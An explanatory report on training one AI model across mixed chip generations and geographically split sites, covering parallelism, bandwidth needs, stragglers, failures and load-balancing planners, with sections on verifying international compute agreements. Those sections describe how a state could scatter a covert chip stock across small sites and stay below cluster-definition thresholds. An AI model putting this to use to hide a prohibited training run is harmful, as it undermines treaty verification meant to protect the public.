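# Training one AI model on mixed chip generations and geographically split clusters

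## What does a large training run need from its chips and its network?

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Developers do this arithmetic on accelerators, which are processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 or Google's TPUs. A single chip would need centuries to train a large model, so developers connect thousands of them in a cluster to train it together. Usually the chips are identical, sit in one place, share a very fast network, and go through each training step together.

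A developer's chips may differ in age and speed. They may also be split across several sites, because no single site has enough electricity or because the developer wants to avoid detection under an international agreement. Training is still possible under these conditions, but it takes longer. The slowdown depends mostly on how much data the chips have to exchange and how fast the links between them are.

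### What happens in one training step

Language models learn from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times, and Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online manual on training with many chips, divides the step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model takes in some tokens and produces predictions. The backward pass then computes the gradients, which are numbers, one per parameter, showing whether a small increase in that parameter would raise or lower the model's error, and how strongly. The optimiser, the rule for updating the model, then uses the gradients to shift each parameter slightly. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore produces 100 billion gradient numbers at every step, and this volume causes most of the trouble with slow networks.

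A batch is the text used in one training step. Hugging Face puts the usual size for recent language models at 4 to 60 million tokens; Meta's first Llama model used about 4 million and DeepSeek about 60 million. Small batches give noisy gradients. In a very large batch, each extra token improves the model less, which puts a soft limit on how many chips can usefully share one step.

Even 4 million tokens are far more than a chip can process at once. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, which quickly fill the chip's memory. The software therefore cuts the batch into microbatches, runs the forward and backward passes on each, and adds up the gradients before making a single update. No microbatch depends on the result of another, so different chips can process them at the same time. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a batch of 1,024 passages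 of about 4,000 tokens each is split among 128 chips that can each hold two passages at a time, so each chip works through four microbatches per step. With 512 chips, each processes only one microbatch, and the step finishes much sooner.

Each chip now holds gradients computed from only its own share of the text. The chips must average these gradients, in an operation called an all-reduce, so that every copy of the model makes the same update. In a synchronous run, no chip starts the next step until all of them have finished the current one, so a slow chip holds up the fast ones.

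The all-reduce can overlap with the backward pass. That pass runs from the model's last layer to its first, so the network can send the last layer's gradients while the chips compute those of earlier layers. If the exchange takes less time than the computation it overlaps with, it adds almost nothing to the step. If it takes longer, the chips sit idle for the difference.

### Data, tensor and pipeline parallelism

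In data parallelism, the arrangement described so far, each chip or group of chips holds a complete copy of the model (a replica) and works on its own part of the batch. The replicas exchange gradients once per step.

A large model needs more than this, because a replica does not fit on a single chip. Hugging Face estimates that training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameters, the gradients and the optimiser's running records. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes before any activations. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so each replica needs at least 14 of them. A common remedy, fully sharded data parallelism, splits this data across the chips and fetches each layer's parameters shortly before use, which increases traffic between chips by about 50%. The other two kinds of parallelism split the computation itself.

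Tensor parallelism needs much faster links than the other two methods. It divides the arithmetic inside each layer, so several chips each do part of the same matrix multiplication and must exchange activations before and after every block of the model. The chapter *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* in How To Scale Your Model, an online textbook by researchers then at Google DeepMind, places these exchanges on the critical path, meaning that the chips cannot continue until the data arrive. In the textbook's simplified picture, each layer needs two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a 40-layer model such as Llama 2 13B would make 160 for every microbatch. Even on the links inside a TPU cluster, which carry about 90 gigabytes per second in each direction, developers can split most models only 8 to 16 ways before communication becomes the bottleneck.

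Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers. Each group sends activations to the next in the forward pass and gradients to the previous one in the backward pass. Since data cross only at the boundaries between groups, How To Scale Your Model recommends the method where links are slow. Its drawback is that groups sit idle while they wait for others to finish, and engineers call this idle time the bubble. Sending many microbatches through in quick succession fills most of the bubble, and DeepSeek published a schedule for its V3 model that fills nearly all of it.

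Large runs combine the parallelism methods and match each to a network link. The methods that communicate most stay inside a cluster. Data parallelism is used between clusters because it exchanges only gradients, once per step, and can overlap that exchange with computation. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres this way, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which cites Google's own paper. Google split the model within groups of 4,096 chips, used data parallelism between the groups, and kept the whole run synchronous.

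### How long a run takes

The duration of a run follows from a short formula:

time = training compute / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. For an ordinary language model, this is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, because each token requires about two operations per parameter in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four in the backward pass. Peak speed is the number of operations per second, FLOP/s, that one chip can perform under ideal conditions. An H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It excludes operations that a chip repeats to save memory, and it falls when chips wait for data or for one another. The worked examples in How To Scale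 Your Model assume utilisation of 40 or 50 percent.

Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training compute is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. On 18,823 TPUs with a peak speed of 459 trillion FLOP/s each, the run would take about 17 days at 50 percent utilisation. If slow links or slow chips cut utilisation to 25 percent, it would take about 34 days.

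The formula assumes identical chips. For a mix of chips, analysts add up the individual speeds and often express the total in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of one H100. That total is accurate for a real run only if the fast chips do not have to wait for the slow ones.

### How much data crosses between sites

A site is a group of chips on a fast local network, connected to other sites by a slower link. Suppose two sites each hold a replica of a model with 100 billion parameters and store each gradient number in 16 bits. A full set of gradients is then 1,600 gigabits. The sites have to exchange their gradients at every step, so if a step lasts 10 seconds, the link has to carry about 160 gigabits per second (Gbps) in each direction.

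The load on each site rises when there are more than two. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, a 2025 paper on low-communication training, uses a standard lower bound for the all-reduce, by which each of R participants sends at least 2 × (1 − 1/R) copies of the gradient. At that minimum, each site sends one copy when there are two sites and 1.8 copies when there are ten, which raises the load per site from 160 Gbps to 288 Gbps. The load stays below 320 Gbps for any number of sites.

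*Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) simulates a run of the same size with a 4.9-second step and finds that ordinary data parallelism needs 471.5 Gbps. That is between the two results of the simple calculation above, which gives 327 Gbps for sending one copy of the gradient in that time and 653 Gbps for sending two.

The 10-second step is a fairly mild assumption, corresponding to about 2,400 H100s with a batch of 16 million tokens and 40 percent utilisation. A bigger cluster finishes each step sooner and has to exchange the same gradients more often. The Llama 3 run above, with a batch of that size, would take a step every 1.6 seconds and need about 700 Gbps between two sites, even though its model is smaller. Model size doesn't affect the bandwidth needed, because doubling the parameters doubles both the gradients and the computing time per step.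 The bandwidth is instead proportional to the useful speed of the whole run divided by the batch size. Owners who add chips therefore need more bandwidth between their sites unless they also enlarge the batch, and too large a batch wastes compute.

Inside a data centre, 160 Gbps is not much bandwidth. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives 400 Gbps or more as the standard for a modern data-centre connection, and a 400 Gbps link would carry the 1,600 gigabits in 4 seconds. A large cluster has many such links. The biggest TPU cluster that *How To Scale Your Model* describes has 2,240 host machines, each with about 200 Gbps of bandwidth for connections outside the cluster.

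Rahman takes 100 megabits per second and a delay of 100 milliseconds as typical of a consumer internet connection. At that speed, one exchange of gradients would take almost four and a half hours, compared with 10 seconds of computing, so the chips would be idle more than 99.9 percent of the time. Tensor parallelism would fail even with unlimited bandwidth, because the delays in its 160 exchanges would add 16 seconds of waiting to every microbatch. Training over ordinary connections became plausible only with methods such as DiLoCo, in which each replica takes many steps alone before it exchanges anything. In the simulations in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), one such method needs only about 1 to 5 Gbps for models of up to 100 billion parameters.

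### Why this matters for verifying an agreement

Governments that agree to limit AI training will want to check that the others comply, and most proposals for doing so focus on the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes the usual reasons. Inspectors can detect large training runs because they need physical infrastructure that draws a lot of power. Governments can deny access to advanced chips. FLOP can also be counted, so an agreement can set a numerical limit.

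Training is harder to detect if it no longer needs one big site. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that developers have already trained several leading models, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, across more than one data centre. They call a run "distributed" when one organisation coordinates distant groups of chips, and "decentralised" when volunteers contribute chips and nobody is in charge. A state that held back chips from an agreement would be running a distributed project. Its covert stock, meaning the chips outside the declarations or inspections that the agreement requires, would probably be scattered, since small sites are harder to find. It would probably also mix chip generations, since the state would be using whatever it had managed to keep back over the years. Kryś and colleagues caution that low-communication training changes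 where the chips can be, but doesn't reduce the amount of compute a run needs.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of a forbidden run that needs 100,000 H100s. If all the chips must be at one site, a verifier can concentrate on sites of that size, which are large and probably detectable. If the run can be split across 20 sites of 5,000 chips each, the verifier has to worry about every site of 5,000. They think a state could likely hide sites of that size and would accept a run costing, say, 30 percent more (an illustrative figure, not a measured one). They recommend tracking the chips themselves from the factory onwards rather than relying on spotting secret data centres.

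Whether separate sites count as one cluster can determine whether a rule applies to them. Executive Order 14110, which the US government issued in 2023 and revoked in January 2025, set a reporting requirement for clusters above 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 Gbps, as Ansari recounts. That speed equals about 100,000 H100s. Each of the 20 sites in Scher and Thiergart's example would reach a twentieth of it, so the sites would reach the speed threshold only if counted together.

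*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a more recent draft treaty, sets a far lower threshold. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Scher and Thiergart's study and Rahman's, and would halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and place those between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. States would also have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, measured by computing speed or memory, and keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many.

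Under this draft, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines total more than 25 Gbps, or if their owner has networked them to perform workloads together. The drafters chose 25 Gbps because it exceeds what internet connections outside data centres offer. The two sites in the example above, with their 160 Gbps, would far exceed the limit. A group of sites that used a low-communication method might stay under 25 Gbps and would still break the rule because its chips work together, but inspectors would have to prove that they do. Scher and colleagues consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

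The choice of 16 chips rests on the duration formula. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. With 16-bit arithmetic, both times double. Scher and colleagues call the two-year run "somewhat impractical", which seems fair for a single set of 16 chips working alone. But a hundred such sets training as one cluster, with no loss of efficiency, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 7.3 days.

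## How much time is lost when fast and slow chips train in step?

No large cluster trains without loss, and part of the loss is waiting. In a synchronous run, a step lasts as long as its slowest participant needs. Giladi, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023), in *DropCompute*, write this as

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, T_N)

where T₁ to T_N are the times that N workers take to process their shares of the batch. A worker here is one replica, and engineers call a worker that finishes late a straggler.

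Some workers are slow at every step because they use older chips. Others are slow only occasionally, because a chip has overheated, a network link has faltered or the worker has received long passages of text. The time lost to older chips depends on how much slower they are, while the time lost to occasional delays depends on how much step times vary and, to a lesser degree, on the number of workers.

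### Old and new chips in the same run

The A100, one generation older than the H100, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, against about 990 trillion for the H100. If an owner connects 10,000 of each and gives every chip the same amount of work, each H100 finishes in 32% of the time an A100 needs and sits idle for the remaining 68%. All 20,000 chips therefore work at A100 speed, for a total of 6.2 exaFLOP/s (6.2 × 10^18 operations per second), or 48% of their combined peak of 13.0 exaFLOP/s. The H100s alone would have delivered 9.9 exaFLOP/s, so adding the A100s made the run slower.

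A short calculation shows when slow chips help. Call the number of fast chips F and their speed f, and the number of slow chips S and their speed s. With equal work, all the chips together deliver (F + S) × s, while the fast ones alone deliver F × f. Adding the slow chips pays only if the first figure is larger, which rearranges to

S / F > f / s − 1

For H100s and A100s, the speed ratio f / s is 3.17, so the owner needs more than 2.17 A100s for every H100. The table applies this to the earlier Llama 3 70B example (6.3 × 10^24 FLOP), again at 50% utilisation.

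| Chips in the run, with equal work | Peak speed delivered (exaFLOP/s) | Share of combined peak | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 9.9 | 100% | 15 days |
| 10,000 H100s and 1 A100 | 3.1 | 32% | 47 days |
| 10,000 H100s and 10,000 A100s | 6.2 | 48% | 23 days |
| 10,000 H100s and 21,700 A100s | 9.9 | 59% | 15 days |
| 10,000 H100s and 30,000 A100s | 12.5 | 65% | 12 days |

When all chips get equal shares of the work, adding a single A100 to a cluster of faster chips more than triples the length of the run. Each further A100 shortens the run a little, but it takes 21,700 of them to recover the original speed. If the owner gave the A100s less work so that all chips finished together, 10,000 of each type could complete the run in about 11 days, whereas equal shares would take 2.1 times as long.

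An owner with three or four generations of chips has to decide which ones to leave out. The total speed is the number of chips kept multiplied by the speed of the slowest one kept, so the best choice is the set with the largest product. Planning software can make this kind of choice. In an experiment in *Tangram* (2026) that added up to twelve V100s (the generation before the A100) to four A100s, two of the planning programs could leave chips unused when including them would have caused a bottleneck.

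Peak speeds give only a rough break-even point, because an older chip lags more on some operations than on others. The experiments in *HeterMoE* (2025) used V100s and newer A40s to train a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised blocks. The V100s computed these blocks about as fast as the A40s but were much weaker at attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a passage to one another. Four V100s reached 84% of the speed of a mixed set of two V100s and two A40s on passages of about 4,000 tokens, but only 52% on passages of 32,000 tokens. An old chip may therefore be worth including for short texts but not for long ones.

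### Passing delays among identical chips

Chips of the same model also run at different speeds in use. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Amazon's training clusters. A chip at 50°C ran at 1.93 GHz, while one at 77°C had slowed to 1.38 GHz to avoid damage. If computing time is inversely proportional to clock speed, the hot chip takes 40% longer to finish its share of the work. A failed network adapter caused a smaller delay. The software rerouted the traffic through another chip's adapter, and each step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4.

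The break-even rule covers these cases too. With a speed ratio of 1.4, hot chips are worth keeping only if there are more than four of them for every ten cool ones, and a healthy cluster has far fewer. Experiments in *Malleus* (2024) support this. Two standard training systems ran more efficiently after a restart without the slow machines than with them. But a restart takes time. Amazon's engineers restart a job at once if a machine slows it by 20% or more, and wait for the next checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) if the slowdown is around 10%.

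Small random variations remain even when every machine is healthy. Suppose that each worker's step time follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2%. About two thirds of the workers then finish within 2% of the average, but the step has to wait for the very last one. Giladi and colleagues use this approximation for the expected length of a step:

E(T) ≈ μ + σ × [0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))]

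Here μ is a worker's average step time and σ is the standard deviation. A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point z(p) standard deviations above the average. With 1,000 workers, the two z values are 3.09 and 3.38, and the bracket comes to about 3.26. The slowest worker is therefore about 3.26 × 2%, or 6.5%, late on average.

This delay grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of workers. By the same formula, it is 5.1% with 100 workers, 7.7% with 10,000 and 8.8% with 100,000. It is also proportional to the standard deviation of step times, so making step times more even reduces the delay much more than using fewer workers does.

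The formula assumes that workers slow down independently, but chips that share a data bus or network connection tend to slow down together, as *High Throughput Synchronous Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) points out. This lowers the expected delay because there are fewer separate chances of a late worker. Real delays also have a much longer tail than a normal distribution, which raises the expected delay. In a test with 100 workers in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (2016), most gradients arrived after 1.4 to 1.8 seconds on average, and the last few took considerably longer, up to 310 seconds.

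### How much real runs lose

The most detailed measurements come from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,079 language-model training jobs that ran on a ByteDance cluster between January and May 2024. Every job used at least 128 chips, and 3.6% used 5,000 or more. The scheduler gave each job only one type of chip, so a mixed cluster would lose time to the speed gap between chip generations on top of whatever these jobs lost.

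ByteDance's monitoring tool sampled a tenth of the training steps and logged when each computation and data transfer began and ended. Lin and colleagues then simulated how long each job would have taken without stragglers, assuming that all operations of the same kind would take the same time. They used the average recorded time for computations and the median for transfers, because a few extremely long transfers would have distorted the average. The simulator replayed the job with these durations and started each operation as soon as the ones it depended on had finished. The slowdown S is the job's duration with stragglers divided by its duration without them, and the share of chip time wasted is 1 − 1/S.

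To test the simulator, Lin and colleagues slowed one worker in a small job by three amounts. The job took 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03 times as long as before, and the simulator's estimates were 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98.

Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of the total chip time across all jobs. The worst-hit 10% of jobs lost at least 21.3% of their chip time, and the worst-hit 1% lost at least 45%. Larger jobs were not clearly more affected than smaller ones, perhaps because engineers monitored them more closely.

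Random variation of the kind in the 2% example explains little of this. In a typical slowed job, most steps were slow by nearly the same factor, which points to lasting causes. Most of the delay arose in computation rather than in the network, and much of it came from the way the software had divided the work:

- **Uneven pipeline stages.** In pipeline parallelism, the last group of chips also has to turn the model's output into predictions and score them. If users divide the layers evenly, this group has too much to do. It accounted for most of the slowdown in 39.3% of the jobs that Lin and colleagues examined for causes. In one test job, its forward pass took about twice as long as the average stage's, and shifting layers by hand made the job 9.9% faster.
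- **Uneven text lengths.** The work of attention grows with the square of a passage's length. One passage of 32,000 tokens therefore needs 32 times as much of it as 32 passages of 1,000 tokens, although the total amount of text is the same. This affected 21.4% of the slowed jobs, which took 1.34 times as long on average. Sharing out the passages more evenly raised the speed of one job by 23.9%.
- **Memory clean-up.** Python, the programming language that controls the training, pauses now and then to free memory. Each worker pauses at a different moment, and all the others wait for it. Making the workers pause together sped up one job with 128 replicas by 12.6%.

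Faulty machines were the main cause in only 1.7% of the slowed jobs, but those jobs took about three times as long as they should have.

The study probably understates the problem. It covers 38.2% of the cluster's jobs and 56.4% of its chip time, because Lin and colleagues excluded jobs that had unusable records or had restarted more than 15 times. They also could not detect a slow chip inside a tensor-parallel group from their records if it delayed every microbatch. But if a company could divide the work evenly, it would recover much of the loss without replacing hardware.

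A later measurement from Tencent gives a similar figure. In *ARGUS*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report a job on 4,096 chips in which many steps took more than twice the normal time, wasting about 7% of the job's compute.

Other studies report much larger losses, usually under worse conditions. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an earlier finding that stragglers affected 59% of jobs with 512 to 1,024 chips and delayed them by 35% on average. That finding appears to come from the FALCON study, which, as Lin and colleagues note, had only 27 jobs of this size and used a cluster where jobs competed for resources. Zhang and Shen (2025), in *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs*, measured a delay of about 32% on identical A100s, but their jobs trained small models with only 4 to 12 workers. At Amazon, finding and removing weak machines cut the average step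 from 17 seconds to 10. That cluster was not typical, since its utilisation afterwards was only 17%, compared with the 38 to 43% that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports for Meta's clusters.

A well-run cluster of identical chips therefore seems to lose roughly 7 to 10% of its chip time to stragglers, and a poorly run or shared one can lose a quarter or more. The operators of a covert stock of ageing chips, with few engineers at each site, would probably struggle to keep losses at the lower end.

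### When a chip stops altogether

A slow chip delays a synchronous run. If a chip breaks, the run stops, and every chip has to restart from the last checkpoint, losing all the work done since then.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s, or one every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance. Of the other 419, about 78% came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Goodput, the share of cluster time spent on useful training steps, still stayed above 90% because software handled almost all the restarts. Engineers had to intervene substantially only three times.

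Failure rates differ a great deal between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another Meta figure, 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips, about five times as many failures per chip as in the Llama run. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 chips, compared with about four for the Llama run (at eight chips per server). The newer job's goodput was 95 to 97%.

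Salpekar and colleagues expect much lower goodput at 100,000 chips. They estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a restart time of up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. This looks pessimistic next to their own data. The failure rate they saw at 32,000 chips, scaled to 100,000, would mean a failure about every 50 minutes, again assuming eight chips per server. The same restart time would then leave about 80%. They propose restarting only the replica that contains the broken chip while the others keep training, which they calculate would raise goodput from 44% to 80%.

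Failures matter much less for smaller clusters. The 10,000 H100s and 10,000 A100s in the example above would fill about 2,500 servers and, at Meta's recent rate, have about six interruptions a day. Even if each restart took 10 minutes, restarts would take up only 4% of the time, whereas giving both kinds of chip equal work wastes 52% of their combined speed.

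## How can the work be shared out so that old and new chips finish together?

Mixed clusters lose speed when every chip gets an equal share of the work, and owners can recover much of it by giving the fast chips more to do. They usually leave the division to a planner, a program that times each type of chip on a small piece of the model, estimates the step time of many possible arrangements and picks the fastest one that fits in memory.

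*Malleus* contains a compact statement of the problem. Suppose that each replica is a pipeline and that each stage of the pipeline is a group of chips. The planner chooses the number of microbatches m for each replica i, and the number of layers l for each stage j, so as to

minimise maxᵢ [ mᵢ × maxⱼ (yᵢⱼ × lᵢⱼ) × τ ]

Here τ is the time a normal group of chips needs for one layer and one microbatch, and y is how many times slower a particular group is. The inner maximum gives the time of the slowest stage in a pipeline, and the outer one gives the time of the slowest pipeline, which determines how long the whole step takes. The microbatches must add up to the full batch, and the layers in each pipeline must add up to the whole model. Both can only be assigned in whole numbers, and every stage must fit in the memory of its chips.

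*Malleus* also proves that a planner can make the two choices separately, first spreading the layers within each pipeline and then dividing the microbatches among the pipelines. If a group of chips is so slow that even one layer would hold up the rest, it gets no layers in the best solution and is left out of the run.

### More text for the faster replicas

The simplest arrangement puts each type of chip in separate replicas and gives the faster replicas more microbatches. For example, an H100 replica is 3.17 times as fast as an A100 replica with the same number of chips, so if the H100 replica takes one second per microbatch, the A100 replica takes 3.17 seconds. The table shows several ways to split a batch between these two replicas and compares each with a perfect split, in which both would finish at the same time.

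| Microbatches to share | Split (H100 / A100) | Step time | Share of ideal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 / 32 | 101.4 s | 48% |
| 64 | 49 / 15 | 49.0 s | 99% |
| 8 | 4 / 4 | 12.7 s | 48% |
| 8 | 6 / 2 | 6.3 s | 96% |
| 7 | 6 / 1 | 6.0 s | 89% |
| 3 | 3 / 0 | 3.0 s | 76% |

With 64 microbatches, rounding each chip's share to a whole number loses almost no performance. With 7, the loss is 11%, and with 3 it is best to leave the A100s idle.

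Numbers this small can occur in large clusters. A batch of 16 million tokens holds about 4,000 passages of 4,000 tokens. If 20,000 chips form 1,000 replicas of 20 chips, and each microbatch is one passage, each pair of replicas has only 8 microbatches to divide between them.

The replicas also have to weight their gradients. In the 49/15 split, a simple mean of the two replicas' average gradients would count each A100 microbatch more than three times as much as each H100 microbatch. The software therefore weights the H100 average by 49/64 and the A100 average by 15/64. The update is then the same as in a run with equal shares, apart from rounding errors.

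Pipelines shift the best split slightly, because a pipeline takes time to fill and empty. With four equal stages, this adds roughly the time of three extra microbatches to each replica. Those three take longer on the A100 replica, so 50/14 becomes a better split than 49/15. *ETH* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a planner developed mainly at the University of Macau, includes this delay in its calculation. It assigns microbatches one at a time, each to the replica where it would delay the end of the step least.

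This method adds little to memory use. A replica processes its microbatches a few at a time, so the memory it needs depends on their size and hardly at all on their total number.

### More layers for the faster stages

Alternatively, a single pipeline can contain both types of chip, with more of the model's layers on the faster ones. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers runs on a pipeline with 8 H100s in one stage and 8 A100s in the other. The best split for speed alone is 61 layers on the H100s and 19 on the A100s, which would reach more than 99% of the ideal speed.

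That division doesn't fit in memory, however. At 16 bytes per parameter, each layer takes 14 gigabytes, so 61 layers need 854 gigabytes, and eight H100s have only 640. They can hold at most 45 layers, before counting activations. The 80-gigabyte A100s have to take the other 35, which limits the pipeline to 55% of the ideal speed, compared with 48% for an even split. Spreading the optimiser state over several replicas would let the H100s hold more layers.

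New chips tend to have this problem because their speed has grown faster than their memory. Yu and colleagues estimate that over five years, speed grew about 16-fold and memory less than 5-fold. They tested two earlier planners that balance by layers, Metis and HexiScale, on a mix of two types of Huawei Ascend chip. With Metis, the slowest chip took 1.27 times as long as the fastest for a model with 350 million parameters, and 1.87 times as long for one with 175 billion. With unlimited memory, the ratio would have stayed between 1.09 and 1.13 for all model sizes.

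Another test used a 13-billion-parameter model and varied the memory available to the faster chip. As that memory shrank, the gap between slowest and fastest grew from 1.11 to 1.87 with layer balancing, but stayed between 1.09 and 1.17 with microbatch balancing.

Layers are also a coarse unit for dividing work. A 40-layer model in eight stages has five layers per stage, so moving one layer changes a stage's work by 20%. Batches are far easier to divide. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on batches with more than 250 times as many passages as the model has layers.

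The order of the stages also matters, because the first stage starts on several microbatches before any gradient comes back and has to keep the activations of all of them. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, therefore puts the chips with the most memory first.

Most systems of this kind allow only one type of chip per stage, so each additional type adds at least one stage and more idle time. *Zorse* (2025) describes how to avoid this by letting different chips share a stage and giving them unequal portions of the text.

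### More chips for the slower groups

An owner can also compensate for slower chips by putting more of them in each replica. Six servers with a total of 48 A100s have 95% of the peak speed of two servers with 16 H100s, so replicas of these two sizes could take equal shares of the batch. In a cluster with 10,000 chips of each type, this would deliver about 96% of the combined peak speed, before any communication losses. This approach is useful when there are too few microbatches for an uneven split.

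The larger replicas have to cut the model into smaller pieces, which complicates the gradient exchange. If one replica keeps a layer on a single chip and another divides it between two, their blocks of gradients have different sizes, and the all-reduce can't average them directly. The software has to rearrange the blocks first. *Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure* (2025) lists this step among the basic parts of mixed-chip training. The crudest solution is to fill the missing parts with empty data and send that too. Yu and colleagues cut the gradients into matching blocks instead, which made the exchange 1.6 to 2.7 times as fast.

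In tensor parallelism, chips of different speeds should not share a group, because the members of a group wait for one another several times in every layer. *Malleus* proves that, for groups of equal size, the best arrangement sorts the chips by speed and groups those next to each other in that order. Its planner never forms a group across servers, and it may put an extremely slow chip in a group by itself. *Sailor* (Strati, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a planner for mixed and scattered chips, also keeps each group within one server, so every group contains only one type of chip.

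### Limits that balancing cannot remove

The A100 does not support the 8-bit floating-point numbers that roughly double the H100's peak speed. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s working in 8-bit deliver 19.8 exaFLOP/s alone, while the same H100s plus 10,000 A100s deliver 13.0 if all of them work in 16-bit. If only the H100 replicas switch to 8-bit, the total rises to 22.9 exaFLOP/s, but the A100s then add 16% to the H100s' speed, down from 32% when all the chips work in 16-bit, and the run averages gradients computed at two precisions. The real differences would be smaller, since developers keep some operations at higher precision even in 8-bit training.

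Chips from different makers add up long sums in different orders, so their rounding errors differ. Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of four chip types and compared the model's error at every step with that of the same training on A100s. The average difference ranged from 0.4% to 1.2%, within the 1.5% they had set as acceptable. Yu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps on two kinds of Ascend chip, and the error curves of the different planners agreed to within about 0.1%. Both results are reassuring, but a full training run can take hundreds of times as many steps, so slow drift is still possible.

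**Communication software.** Nvidia's and AMD's libraries for exchanging data between chips look similar to a programmer but don't work with each other. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) first passed the data through the servers' ordinary processors and memory. This was slow, so they built a direct path between the two makers' chips. Training often froze during development, and making it reliable took a lot of debugging.

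Tang and colleagues also built a direct path, which reduced the average transfer delay by a factor of ten. On 1,408 chips, though, using the slow path made steps only 10% longer, because most transfers overlapped with computation.

Both teams mixed chip types only across pipeline stages, where one group of chips just has to send data to the next. They kept gradient averaging and tensor parallelism within one maker's chips. Someone with chips from several makers may therefore have to divide the model's layers among them, the method that memory limits affect most. Someone with H100s and A100s can use one communication library throughout, and so can divide the batch instead.

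### How much speed the experiments recovered

The main tests used very different points of comparison:

| Source | Chips | Model size (parameters) | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strati and colleagues (simulated) | A100s and V100s, up to 512 | 350 million | Three other planners | 1.15 to 2.03 times as fast |
| Yu and colleagues | Two kinds of Ascend chip, up to 1,024 | 350 million to 175 billion | Metis and HexiScale | 1.2 to 2.0 times as fast |
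| *Malleus* | Up to 64 A800s, some slowed on purpose | 32 to 110 billion | Standard software, unadjusted | 2.6 to 5.3 times as fast |
| Hu and colleagues | 8 Nvidia H200s and 8 AMD MI325Xs | 7 and 8 billion | The Nvidia server alone | 94% and 98% of its speed |
| Tang and colleagues | Two to four types, up to 2,432 | 100 billion | Sum of each type's separate speed | 77% to 116% |

The largest speed-ups in the table come from comparisons with weak baselines, so they are poor evidence of how much balancing helps. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the fastest Ascend chip had a peak speed of 376 trillion FLOP/s and the slowest 280 trillion. With equal numbers of the two, replacing equal shares of the work with perfectly balanced ones can speed up training by at most 17%. Their planner beat Metis by 32 to 84% on this pair, so most of the gain must have come from something else, probably from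 avoiding the memory shortages that layer balancing runs into. When they reduced the batch to four passages, which left almost nothing to divide, their planner's lead over both other planners shrank to between 2 and 10%.

Yu and colleagues also tried a much simpler plan on A100s and RTX 3090 gaming chips. It put each chip type in its own pipeline and optimised each pipeline separately. This matched the speed of the full search's plan for two of the five models and was 1.17 to 1.36 times slower for the other three.

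Chen, Mo and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Poseidon* that the usual baselines are poor. They tried every possible arrangement on a cluster of 32 chips of two kinds. The plans from Metis and HexiScale took up to 1.91 and 1.47 times as long per step, respectively, as the best arrangement, partly because such planners skip many arrangements to save time. They also found that the formula most of these planners use for step time can be off by a factor of up to 1.32 because it ignores the overlap between communication and computation.

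The comparison in *Sailor* has two weaknesses. Strati and colleagues ran it in their own simulator, although its time estimates were off by only 4.5% on average when checked against real mixed hardware. They also stopped Metis after 300 seconds and used the best plan it had found by then.

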